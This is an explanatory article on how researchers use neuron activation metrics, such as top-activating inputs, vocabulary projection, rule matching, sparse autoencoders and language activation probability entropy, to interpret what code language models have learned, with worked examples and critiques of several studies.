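# Neuron activation metrics for explaining what a code language model has learned

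## Neurons, activations and code language models

A code language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a program and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Most current models are transformers, which pass their input through a stack of similar layers. Training on large collections of code sets a model's millions or billions of numerical weights, but nobody specifies what any of them is for. Researchers can test a model's output or examine its internal values to find out whether it has learned what a `for` loop is or whether it distinguishes Python from Java.

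Neuron activation metrics are one way to study what a code language model has learned. Each layer of the model contains several thousand small units called neurons, each of which outputs a number, its activation, at every position of the input. Researchers record these activations over many programs and compute a score that links a neuron to something recognisable in the code, such as a keyword or a programming language. This requires access to the model's weights, so researchers use open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Most of these models are small, and several of the 2026 studies are preprints that nobody has yet replicated.

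### How code becomes tokens

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. The usual way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large corpus. The aim is compression, as *From Where Words Come* (2026) notes, and the method does not use grammar. *OpenCoder* (2024) describes OpenCoder-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter code model with a vocabulary of 96,640 tokens. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it at the network's input.

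Compilers also cut code into tokens, but they follow the grammar of the language. A compiler always splits `x+1` into an identifier, an operator and a literal, regardless of extra spaces. With byte-pair encoding, extra spaces can make a large difference. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives the example of `.factorial`, which one tokenizer splits into `.factor` and `ial`. Adding a space after the dot changes the tokens to `.` and ` factorial`. The program's meaning stays the same, but in this example the space changed the model's translation of it into another language from wrong to right. Byte-pair encoding can also merge symbols with each other. In *Are you going to finish that?* (2026), punctuation in code fell in the middle of a longer token at a rate of 50% or more for every tokenizer tested except Gemma's, where the rate was about 17%.

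Indentation can change which token represents a keyword. Common tokenizers split the last space off a run of spaces and leave it attached to the next word, as *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) describes. A `for` indented by four spaces therefore becomes a three-space token followed by ` for`, with a leading space, while an unindented `for` is plain `for`. These are two separate vocabulary entries. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, compared their embeddings in OpenCoder-1.5B and found a cosine similarity of 0.056, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, which is no closer than a random pair of tokens. So a neuron that responds to an unindented `for` may be responding to that one vocabulary entry, and further tests would be needed to show whether it also responds to loops inside functions.

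Tokenization can limit which parts of a programming language researchers can study. Wilam built test prompts for 188 Python constructs and kept a construct only if at least 80% of its prompts had the same token at the position of interest. A construct is one named piece of the language, such as the `for` loop or the builtin `len`. Nineteen constructs failed, including function calls, comparisons and lists, mostly because the tokenizer had merged a symbol with the text next to it.

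### The residual stream and the MLP block

The model keeps a vector for each token position (2,240 numbers long in OpenCoder-1.5B). The vector starts as the token's embedding. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and then the multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, also called a feed-forward network, works on each position separately. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts those scores into probabilities.

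*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron as reading from this stream and writing to it. The neuron reads by taking the dot product of the stream and a weight vector, which measures how far the stream points in that vector's direction. It writes by adding a multiple of another fixed vector to the stream.

In an older MLP block each neuron has one reading vector. Llama-type models, OpenCoder included, use a gated block called SwiGLU, which Shazeer proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and there each neuron has two. Write x for the residual stream at one position, after a normalisation step. Leaving out bias terms, the neuron computes:

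- the gate branch: g = w_gate · x, then Swish(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))
- the up branch: u = w_up · x
- the activation: a = Swish(g) × u
- the contribution to the stream: a × w_out

Swish leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero, so the gate mostly determines whether a neuron contributes anything. Finally, the down-projection sums the contributions of all the neurons in the block.

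As a toy example, suppose the residual stream has width three, with x = (1, 2, −1), and a neuron has w_gate = (0.5, 1, 0.5), w_up = (1, −1, 0.5) and w_out = (0, 0.5, −1). The gate gives g = 0.5 + 2 − 0.5 = 2, and Swish(2) is about 1.76. The up branch gives u = 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.5. The activation is 1.76 × −1.5, or about −2.64, and the neuron adds roughly (0, −1.32, 2.64) to the stream.

For the input x = (−1, 0, 0), the same neuron's gate is g = −0.5. Swish(−0.5) is about −0.19, because Swish dips slightly below zero for small negative inputs. The up branch gives −1, so the activation is +0.19.

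In the first case, the gate was open and the activation was strongly negative; in the second, the gate was below zero and the activation was weakly positive. Both cases matter beyond this toy example. Gerstner and Schütze report that strong activations occur with both signs in gated neurons, and they found neurons for which the small negative values of Swish matter. They also note that flipping the signs of both w_up and w_out leaves a neuron's behaviour unchanged. The sign of an activation therefore can't be interpreted without knowing w_out, and a metric that counts only large positive activations will miss neurons that respond just as strongly with negative ones.

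### What researchers count as a neuron

Researchers could reasonably record either of two values for the toy neuron, and the literature uses both. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) record the gate branch after its nonlinearity and call a neuron active when that value is above zero. By this rule, the toy neuron is active on the first input and inactive on the second. Wilam records the product of the two branches, just before the down-projection, which is −2.64 on the first input and +0.19 on the second.

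*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2025) also counts units in the attention modules, which changes the totals a great deal. Counting only MLP neurons, OpenCoder-1.5B has 147,456, with 6,144 in each of its 24 layers. For the larger models, the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists 32 layers of 11,008 MLP neurons for CodeLlama 7B and 32 layers of 14,336 for OpenCoder-8B, whose design closely follows Llama-3.1-8B.

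| Study | Model | What one neuron is | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargaran and colleagues | CodeLlama 7B | gate branch of an MLP unit | 352,256 |
| Kargaran and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | gate branch of an MLP unit | 458,752 |
| Wilam | OpenCoder-1.5B | product of gate and up branches | 147,456 |
| Yin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | units in MLP and attention modules | about 1.5 million |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | units in MLP and attention modules | about 4.8 million |

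The same Llama model is listed with 458,752 neurons in one count and about 1.5 million in another. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the layer sizes in the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) would give an MLP-only count of 64 × 27,648 = 1,769,472. The larger totals are also approximate. The percentages that Yin and colleagues print beside their neuron counts imply totals of about 1.37 million and 4.6 million.

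Percentages also depend on how a paper defines a neuron. Yin and colleagues report a set of 4,656 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B as 0.34% of the total, but the same set would be 1.0% of the MLP neurons. When one paper reports that under 1% of neurons are specific to some language and another reports a different share, the difference may come entirely from which units each paper includes in the total. Raw counts are also hard to compare, because a unit that qualifies when measured by its gate may not qualify when measured by its product.

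There is some evidence that what a neuron appears to respond to also depends on whether one reads the gate, the up branch or their product. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) measured how strongly each neuron's response concentrated on a few frequencies, the natural building blocks of modular addition, in a small transformer that had learned that task. The average concentration was 0.360 for the gate, 0.371 for the up branch and 0.220 for their product, yet a simple classifier could recover the task information perfectly from any of the three. These figures come from a single training run on a toy problem, so they are weak evidence of the effect's size in a code model, but they give a reason not to assume that gate and product readings of the same neurons will agree.

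From here on, "neuron" means one hidden unit of an MLP block unless a study counts something else.

### What code makes easier, and harder

Code suits this kind of work better than prose because a parser, the program that checks code against the grammar, builds a syntax tree that gives every piece of the text a definite place. The parser can tell the `for` of a loop from the `for` inside a list comprehension, and both from the word "for" in a comment. For English, a researcher would need a tagger to infer each word's role, and taggers make mistakes. Yin and colleagues use the syntax tree to label each token with a node type, such as a function definition or a binary operation. Wilam uses Python's grammar to draw up the inventory itself, which contains 63 grammar entries that appear as text of their own and 143 builtin names.

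Code can also be run, so a function that a model writes either passes or fails its unit tests (small programs that call the function and check what it returns), and nobody has to judge whether the answer reads well.

However, programming languages borrow from one another. Kargaran and colleagues give `if`, `for`, `while` and `return` as examples of keywords that many languages share. All four are also English words. A neuron that is active on `return` in Python files could be responding to Python, to the keyword in any language, or to the English word. This makes it harder to identify language-specific neurons, meaning neurons that a metric assigns to one programming language.

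### Loss, perplexity and pass@k

Finding out whether a neuron matters requires a measure of how well the model performs. The most direct measure is the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Because the logarithm is natural, the loss is in nats. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 nats, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.01 gives 4.6. A difference in loss corresponds to a ratio of probabilities, so if the loss on a token rises by 0.4 nats, its probability has fallen to about two thirds of what it was (e^(−0.4) ≈ 0.67). Researchers usually average the loss over tokens, but Yin and colleagues' formula sums it over the whole sample, so longer programs have larger losses.

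Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Kargaran and colleagues use perplexity to measure the effect of switching neurons off. Absolute rises in perplexity are hard to compare between languages with different starting points, because the same increase in loss raises perplexity more when the loss starts higher. An extra 0.1 nats takes perplexity from 2.72 to 3.00 if the average loss started at 1, and from 20.1 to 22.2 if it started at 3.

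Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all the unit tests, so it evaluates whole programs rather than single tokens. If c of n attempts at a problem pass, the usual estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. For example, two passes in ten attempts give a pass@3 of 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. Yin and colleagues generate exactly three solutions per problem and report pass@3, so each problem counts as either solved or unsolved.

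They do this on HumanEval-X, a benchmark that has the same 164 programming problems in C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript. Solving one more or one fewer problem changes a score by 0.6 percentage points.

Loss and pass@k do not always change together. A small rise in loss may leave the most likely token unchanged at every position, so the generated program stays the same. A single misplaced bracket, however, can make a program fail every test while barely changing the average loss over its tokens.

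### Three questions about a neuron

Suppose a neuron has a high activation whenever the model reaches the end of a `for` header, right before the colon, and someone reports it as "a `for`-loop neuron". That label could mean any of three things.

An explanation of a neuron could be a claim about what makes it active, for example that loop headers do and other code does not. Testing this claim requires varied inputs but no intervention in the model. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) consider only the question of what makes a neuron active, which they write as a function from the input to the activation, and they treat explanations based on a neuron's output as a separate kind.

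A claim about a neuron could also describe its effect on the output. For example, its output vector might raise the probability of a colon. The inputs that activate the neuron don't establish this effect, because two neurons could be active on exactly the same loop headers while one raises the colon's probability and the other lowers it. Gerstner and Schütze compared reading and writing vectors in 12 models and found some neurons that strengthen the direction they detect and others that remove it.

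A third claim is that the model needs the neuron, which can be tested by removing it and measuring how much the loss rises. A neuron can fail this test while passing the other two, because a hundred others may also raise the probability of the colon. Removing many neurons at once has a different problem, which is that any network gets worse if enough of it is removed. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) therefore uses a random control. It removes the 5% of neurons that respond most to a construct's role, 7,373 of them, and measures the loss at positions where the grammar decides the next token, such as the colon. It then subtracts the increase in loss caused by removing a random set of the same size. If the difference is near zero, the neurons may still respond to loops, but the model predicts the colon about as well without them as it does without the random set.

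## Describing a neuron by the inputs that activate it and the tokens it promotes

People usually arrive at a label such as "`for`-loop neuron" by running a large body of text through the model, looking at the places where the neuron's activation was highest, and writing down what they have in common. A second method uses the neuron's output weights instead of text to find which tokens the neuron makes more likely. Both methods are simple and need no training.

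### Top-activating inputs

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, set out the method in the form that a study of code models later adopted. They describe each neuron as a small memory, in which the reading vector is a key that matches some pattern in the input and the writing vector is the value stored with it. To find out what a key matches, they used three steps:

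1. Run every sentence of a corpus through the model and record the neuron's activation at the end of every prefix. For `return len(s)`, the prefixes are `return`, `return len`, `return len(` and so on.
2. Sort the prefixes by activation and keep the top 25.
3. Ask a person to name any pattern that at least three of the 25 share.

The model was a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia text, with 65,536 neurons. Graduate students labelled the lists of top prefixes for 160 neurons, ten per layer, and found at least one pattern for every neuron. For example, the top prefixes for one neuron in layer 1 all ended in the word "substitutes", and those for one in layer 16 were about television shows. Repeated words and phrases dominated layers 1 to 9, while topics became more common from layer 10 upwards.

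The students found 3.6 patterns per neuron on average, so a label that names only one pattern leaves out much of the list. All the patterns together covered only 65–80% of the prefixes.

Geva and colleagues also ran a test that didn't rely on human labeling. They deleted the first, the last or a random token from the top 50 examples for each of 1,600 neurons and measured how much the activation changed. Deleting the last token changed it the most, though less in the upper layers than in the lower ones. That fits the students' labels, since a neuron that responds to a topic should depend less on the final word.

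### Vocabulary projection

Multiplying a neuron's writing vector by the unembedding matrix, which produces the model's token scores, gives one number per token. The neuron promotes the tokens with the largest numbers. Researchers call this method vocabulary projection, or the logit lens.

The toy neuron from the previous section has w_out = (0, 0.5, −1). Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, whose columns in the unembedding matrix are (0, 1, −1) for `:`, (1, 0, 0.5) for `in` and (2, 1, 0) for `)`. The dot products are 1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, so the neuron promotes the colon most when its activation is positive. Its activation on the first toy input was −2.64, which lowers the colon's score by 2.64 × 1.5, or about 4, and raises the score of `in` by about 1.3. Because activations in a gated model can be negative, a researcher should read the tokens with the lowest dot products as well as those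 with the highest.

Geva and colleagues tested whether the two methods agree. For each neuron, they compared the token it promoted most with the token that came next in its top example. In layers 1 to 10 these almost never matched. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% that random guessing would give. Some neurons matched much more often. For example, one neuron in layer 15 promoted "each", which was the next word in 68% of its top 50 examples.

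They suggest that the match may be poor in lower layers because those layers use a different coordinate system from the output, so the unembedding matrix doesn't apply to them. A neuron's promoted tokens are also a poor guide to what its whole layer does. Hundreds of neurons are active in a layer at once, and in at least two thirds of the examples, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every neuron in it.

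Geva and co-workers showed in a 2022 follow-up that each writing vector can be viewed as an update that raises the probability of a small set of related tokens, according to the summary in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026).

### Feed-forward layers in two code models

Haider, Farooq and colleagues (2024) applied the method to code in *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models*. They studied two models that are now several generations old: CodeGen-Mono, which specialises in Python, and PolyCoder, which was trained on twelve languages. Each has 2.7 billion parameters, 32 layers and 327,680 MLP neurons. The researchers took inputs from 5,000 GitHub files each of Python, Go and Java, and for every neuron they kept the 50 code prefixes that activated it most.

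Reading all 327,680 lists by hand was impractical, so they searched them for text patterns. For the numerical library NumPy, usually abbreviated to `np` in code, the search found 114,020 neurons with at least one match among their top 50, or 35% of the model's neurons. The paper prints the search pattern as `np.`, but an unescaped dot in a regular expression matches any character, so taken literally the pattern would also match the word `input`. The printed form may be shorthand, but if it isn't, the count is too high. They then randomly sampled 15 to 25 of the matching neurons per layer, spread over neurons with few and many matches, and read those lists by hand.

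Neurons in the lower layers mostly responded to keywords and short strings. A CodeGen neuron in layer 1 responded to `frame` and one in layer 7 to `assert`. Neurons in higher layers seemed to respond more to topics. One in layer 14 responded to calls such as `np.sin` and a comment containing an equation, and one in layer 26 to code about images. This pattern had exceptions, since a PolyCoder neuron in layer 8 already grouped different ways of reporting errors in Java.

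Some of these labels have simpler alternatives. Haider and colleagues concede that their "slicing" neuron in layer 11 might just respond to the colon. They also report a Java neuron for loops near the top of PolyCoder. Its three printed examples are all loop headers, but they also all end in `) {`, as `if` headers do. The examples don't show whether the neuron responds to loops or to `) {`.

They edited the model to test whether the neurons they had found affected its predictions. They chose a library or method name, set to zero the keys of neurons that had it among their top 50 prefixes, and measured how often the model still predicted the right next token. For NumPy, one such prediction was `array` after `val = np.`. They ran the same measurement on 10,000 lines of code that didn't use the library.

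| Model and language | Target | Accuracy on target, before → after | Accuracy on other code, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, Python | `np.` | 61.1% → 41.1% | 61.5% → 58.1% |
| CodeGen, Python | `torch.` | 59.3% → 48.4% | 61.7% → 60.7% |
| PolyCoder, Python | `np.` | 55.2% → 41.3% | 80.2% → 76.2% |
| PolyCoder, Python | `torch.` | 54.6% → 34.8% | 79.9% → 77.4% |
| PolyCoder, Go | `log.` | 69.2% → 62.1% | 71.5% → 70.6% |
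| PolyCoder, Go | `time.` | 67.2% → 35.4% | 71.5% → 64.6% |
| PolyCoder, Java | `.equals(` | 75.6% → 63.1% | 79.9% → 77.9% |
| PolyCoder, Java | `.get(` | 47.7% → 23.5% | 79.8% → 68.9% |

Accuracy fell more on the target than on other code in every row. Haider and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge is localised and that they can edit it precisely.

I would be wrong to call this nothing, but the evidence is weaker than that conclusion.

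The paper reports no random control. The drop on the target could therefore be partly because predictions at that position are easy to disrupt, since choosing the right method name after `np.` is a different task from predicting an average token. It is also unclear how many neurons Haider and colleagues masked. Their stated rule would remove 35% of CodeGen's neurons for NumPy, but they write that they deactivated only a small percentage and left polysemantic neurons (those that respond to several unrelated things) alone.

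They also projected each layer's output onto the vocabulary and compared its top token with the model's final prediction. In CodeGen, the top tokens from the first 15 layers never matched the final prediction, and the match rate rose steeply only in the last few layers. Lists of promoted tokens from the lower half of a code model therefore need the same caution as those from Geva and colleagues' Wikipedia model.

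### Matching neurons to written rules

Reading lists by hand leaves a lot to the reader. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, replaced the reader with a rule that a program can check. They studied how Llama3-8B and three other models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". First they used causal tests to find the neurons that mattered most for the answer, 200 in each of 16 layers for each operator. Then they wrote down families of rules, such as "the result lies between 150 and 180" or "the first operand is even", and compared each neuron with each rule:

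1. Record the neuron's activation on every prompt.
2. List the prompts that fit the rule, and call their number k.
3. List the k prompts on which the neuron's activation is highest.
4. Count the prompts that are on both lists and divide by k. If the result is at least 0.6, the neuron matches the rule.

Step 3 changes for direct heuristics, the paper's term for cases where the neuron itself promotes the right answer. The program multiplies the neuron's activation on each prompt by the score that the neuron's vocabulary projection gives to the correct answer, and ranks the prompts by the product. For indirect heuristics, it ranks the prompts by activation alone. Neurons that implement indirect heuristics typically respond to one operand, and later layers use the information they output.

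A small Python example shows the difference. The rule is "the next token is the colon that ends a `for` header", and the numbers are invented.

| Prompt | Next token | Fits the rule | Activation | Score for next token | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `for x in xs` | `:` | yes | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.70 |
| `for i in range(9)` | `:` | yes | 2.6 | 0.9 | 2.34 |
| `for k in d` | `:` | yes | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.89 |
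| `for a, b in p` | `:` | yes | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.08 |
| `[x for x in xs` | `]` | no | 2.8 | −0.2 | −0.56 |
| `if x in xs` | `:` | no | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.16 |
| `while n > 0` | `:` | no | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| `print(x` | `)` | no | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Four prompts fit, so k = 4. Ranked by activation alone, the top four prompts are two `for` headers, the list comprehension and the `if` header. The overlap is 2/4 = 0.5, so the neuron fails. When the prompts are ranked by the product instead, the list comprehension drops out because the neuron lowers the score of `]`, and a third `for` header takes its place. The overlap is 3/4 = 0.75, so the neuron passes as a direct heuristic.

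However, a different rule fits the neuron better. Five prompts are headers that contain `in` and end with a colon, and these are the five with the largest products, so the rule scores 1. The algorithm can match a neuron to several rules, but only to rules that someone has written down. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which arises because they chose the rule types themselves after looking at activation patterns.

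They had no correct labels to calibrate the threshold against, so they chose 0.6 by estimating false matches and missed matches by hand and balancing the two. How strict this threshold is depends on the rule, because a neuron that ranked prompts at random would score k divided by the total number of prompts on average. For "the first operand is even", that is about 0.5, so a slight preference for even numbers is enough to reach 0.6. For a narrow range of results, the chance level is close to zero, so 0.6 is much harder to reach. Anyone who applies the method to code should report the chance level next to the score, especially for common constructs.

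With this threshold, 91% of the important neurons matched at least one rule. Setting all the neurons for one rule to zero reduced accuracy on prompts that fit the rule from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy fell less on prompts that didn't fit. This supports the matches as a group, though not each label separately. These results don't show whether the same neurons do the same job when a sum appears inside a program.

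### Descriptions written by another model

A language model can also read a neuron's activations and describe the neuron. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 received passages with the neuron's activation next to each token and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability*.

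The explanation is then scored by simulation. A model reads the explanation and a passage, without access to the real activations, and predicts an activation for each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. EleutherAI, a research group, points out that this method favours overly broad explanations.

Suppose a neuron is active only on the `for` of a loop, and the explanation is "the word *for*". If the test passages contain loops and no other use of the word, every prediction is right and the correlation is 1. If a 20-token passage contains one loop `for` and one "for" in a comment, the explanation wrongly predicts activity on the second. Half of its positive predictions are false, but the correlation is still 0.69. The score therefore depends heavily on whether the test passages include cases that could prove the explanation wrong.

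OpenAI released GPT-4's explanations for all 307,200 neurons in the model and reported that they were worse than human-written ones. The vast majority scored poorly, according to the announcement reposted by AI Singapore (2024). Scores improved when GPT-4 had to think of counterexamples and revise its explanations.

Even the high scores were unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 itself rated as well explained. When an explanation implied that a neuron would be active, the neuron was active only 64% of the time. The paper also intervened on the neurons to test whether they carried the concepts named in their explanations, and found little to no causal effect.

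More recent work has tested the scoring metrics. Oikarinen and colleagues simulated a neuron that matched a concept perfectly, then removed some of the concept's labels so that the description no longer covered everything the neuron responded to. A good metric should give the incomplete description a lower score.

Precision, the share of predicted activations that are real, didn't change. Accuracy fell by 0.25 when the neuron was active about half the time but by only 0.0005 when it was active on one input in a thousand. The F1-score, which combines precision with recall (the share of real activations that the description predicts), fell by about 0.33 at every frequency. Many code constructs are rare, so a description of a neuron that responds to one builtin can miss many of that builtin's uses and still have almost perfect accuracy.

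### What the top of the list leaves out

A neuron's top examples show only a tiny part of what it does. Haider and colleagues' Python files contain about 23 million tokens, based on their figures for lines and tokens per line, so fifty prefixes are roughly two in every million. If a neuron responded very strongly to a few NumPy calls and moderately to thousands of ordinary assignments, the list would show only the NumPy calls.

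The list also depends on the corpus. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the top ten sentences for individual neurons in four collections of English text. Their "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's final sentence vector, not hidden units of an MLP block, but the procedure was the same. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from one set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking objects out of bags and pockets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

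Bolukbasi and colleagues then replaced the neurons with random directions in the same space. Annotators agreed on a pattern for 82% of the random directions, compared with 80% of the neurons and 14% of randomly drawn sets of sentences. A pattern in the sentences that most activate a neuron is therefore weak evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit, because most random directions also produce one. They attribute this partly to similar sentences lying close together in the model's space, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often alike. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences differ between collections.

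The same thing seems to happen in a code model. Haider and colleagues print a separate list for each language, and neuron 4 in layer 1 of PolyCoder appears in two of them, labelled "keyword `runtime`" on Go files and "keyword `add`" on Python files. Assuming the numbering is the same in both lists, one neuron received two unrelated labels because the files were different. A single case doesn't show how common this is, but it is a reason to build the list from several languages and more than one collection of repositories.

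### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Different corpora can also reveal different things that a neuron responds to, because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Haider and colleagues found a CodeGen neuron in layer 29 whose top inputs included a line reading data from a buffer, a comment about an image and a class declaration. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tahimic and Cheng, 2025) cites another neuron that responds to Python syntax, academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text.

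The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2022. A model in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions. For example, three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), where each pair gives the outputs of the first and second neurons for one feature. Each neuron responds to more than one feature, but the two outputs together identify which feature is present. This works as long as the features rarely occur at the same time.

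If this is how code models store constructs, better labels for each neuron won't help much, because the neuron is the wrong unit to study. Some researchers instead split each neuron's weights into parts, while others look for features in the combined activity of many neurons.

### Splitting a neuron's weights

Polysemantic neurons often have unreadable vocabulary projections, with unrelated tokens mixed together at the top. Avrahamy and colleagues try to separate these tokens with a method called ROTATE, which uses kurtosis, a measure of how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If a neuron raised 10 tokens out of 1,000 by the same amount and left the rest at zero, its projection would have a kurtosis of about 98.

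They first checked that high kurtosis is associated with a single clear meaning. An earlier study had identified neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that each promote one concept. The median neuron in this group had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95% in OLMo.

ROTATE starts from a neuron's weight vector and searches for a vector whose projection has higher kurtosis, with a penalty for pointing too far from the original. When it finds one, it hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times in total. The results, which Avrahamy and colleagues call vocabulary channels, are meant to be the neuron's separate meanings. No text passes through the model during this search, so the choice of corpus can't affect which channels it finds. However, the written descriptions of the channels use top-activating examples, so they still partly depend on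 the corpus.

To test each description, a language model wrote 40 examples that fitted it and 40 that didn't. The description passed if the neuron's activation was significantly higher on the first set. Between 46% and 71% of the channels passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 17–25% for a random baseline. In direct comparisons, descriptions that combined a neuron's channels won two to three times as often as descriptions based on top-activating inputs. These are large gains, though more than 40% of the channels failed in three of the four layers tested. The results come from 100 random neurons in each tested layer of two general-purpose models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it.

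### Sparse autoencoders on code

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. It converts each vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original vector from that list. Each entry in the list is a feature with its own direction in the model's space. Written out for a vector x:

- the features: f = JumpReLU(x · W_enc + b_enc), which sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero
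- the reconstruction: x̂ = f · W_dec + b_dec
- the training loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f)

The first part of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features. Ideally, each feature then has one meaning, even where the neurons don't.

Tahimic and Cheng used this method to look for features that indicate whether a program will be correct. They gave Gemma-2-2b about 1,000 short Python problems, each with three test cases, and recorded the residual stream just before the model began its answer. Pretrained autoencoders turned each vector into a list of feature activations eight times as long. To predict errors, they chose the feature whose average activation differed most, relative to its variation, between failed and successful attempts.

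The best error feature had a recall of 0.985, a precision of 0.703 and an F1-score of 0.821. Tahimic and Cheng describe it as a reliable error alarm, which seems too generous. Their percentages for the later experiments fit a test set of 116 correct and 272 incorrect programs. On such a set, calling every program incorrect would match the feature, with a precision of 0.70, a recall of 1 and an F1-score of 0.82. The AUROC, the probability that a random incorrect program gets a higher score than a random correct one, was only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

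To change the model's behaviour, they picked a different feature, one that was active more often before correct programs, and added its direction to the residual stream. This fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones, or 11 and 17 programs on the same estimate of the test set. When they edited the weights so that the model could no longer write this direction, 83.6% of the correct programs failed, compared with 19.0% for a control feature. The model often produced only comments or nothing, so the direction may have more to do with producing code than with getting it right.

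The autoencoder didn't remove polysemanticity either. The error feature promoted variants of `None`, which could plausibly relate to failure, but it also responded to tokens from unrelated foreign languages.

Sparse autoencoders offer features that no single neuron represents, and researchers can add or remove those features to test them. But they must train and tune another network, and its reconstruction of the model's activations is never exact. In *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, Bai and Ma (2024) argue that this error adds noise to any interpretation. They built sparsity into a GPT-2-sized model from the start and report interpretability scores up to 103% higher than for a standard model. However, that approach can't explain an existing code model.

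It is also uncertain how much easier the features are to interpret than ordinary neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the difference is small. In Avrahamy and colleagues' tests, autoencoder features described neurons less well than vocabulary channels did, with 33–49% passing. That comparison puts the autoencoders at a disadvantage because they were trained on the residual stream, not to decompose individual neurons.

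## Counting how often a neuron is active in each programming language

Researchers can count how often a neuron is active in each language, using every token rather than only the neuron's top-activating inputs. If a neuron is active on most tokens of Go files and on hardly any tokens of Java or Python files, it may be related to Go. The usual metric for this is language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduced for natural languages such as French and Chinese. Two groups have since tried it on programming languages, with different results.

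### Calculating LAPE

Under LAPE, a neuron is active when its gate branch is above zero. The calculation for each neuron has three steps:

1. Run text in each language k through the model and find p_k, the share of tokens on which the neuron is active.
2. Divide each p_k by the sum over all languages, so that the results, q_k, add up to 1.
3. Compute the entropy: LAPE = −Σ q_k ln q_k.

The entropy is close to zero if almost all of the neuron's activity falls in one language. It reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of languages, if the neuron is equally active in all of them. For three languages the maximum is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. The neurons in this example are invented:

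| Neuron | Java | C# | Python | After normalisation | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50, 0.46, 0.04 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.94, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.94, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.28 |

Neuron A is active in both Java and C#, so its entropy is fairly high. Neuron B is active almost only in Java. Neuron C is rarely active in any language, but it has the same low entropy as B because normalisation removes the overall level of activity.

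To exclude neurons like C, Tang and colleagues also require a neuron's activation probability to exceed a threshold in at least one language. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the probabilities pooled across all neurons and languages. The neuron's entropy must also be in the lowest 1%. They assign a neuron that meets both conditions to every language in which its probability exceeds the threshold.

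Kargaran and colleagues found that the 95th percentile was 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B, so under these rules a neuron must be active on more than half of all tokens in at least one language. A neuron that responded only to Go's `:=` operator could never qualify, because most tokens in a Go file are something else. The lowest 1% also always contains neurons, whether or not the model has any that are specific to a language. Selecting some is therefore no evidence that language-specific neurons exist, and researchers have to test the selected neurons by removing them.

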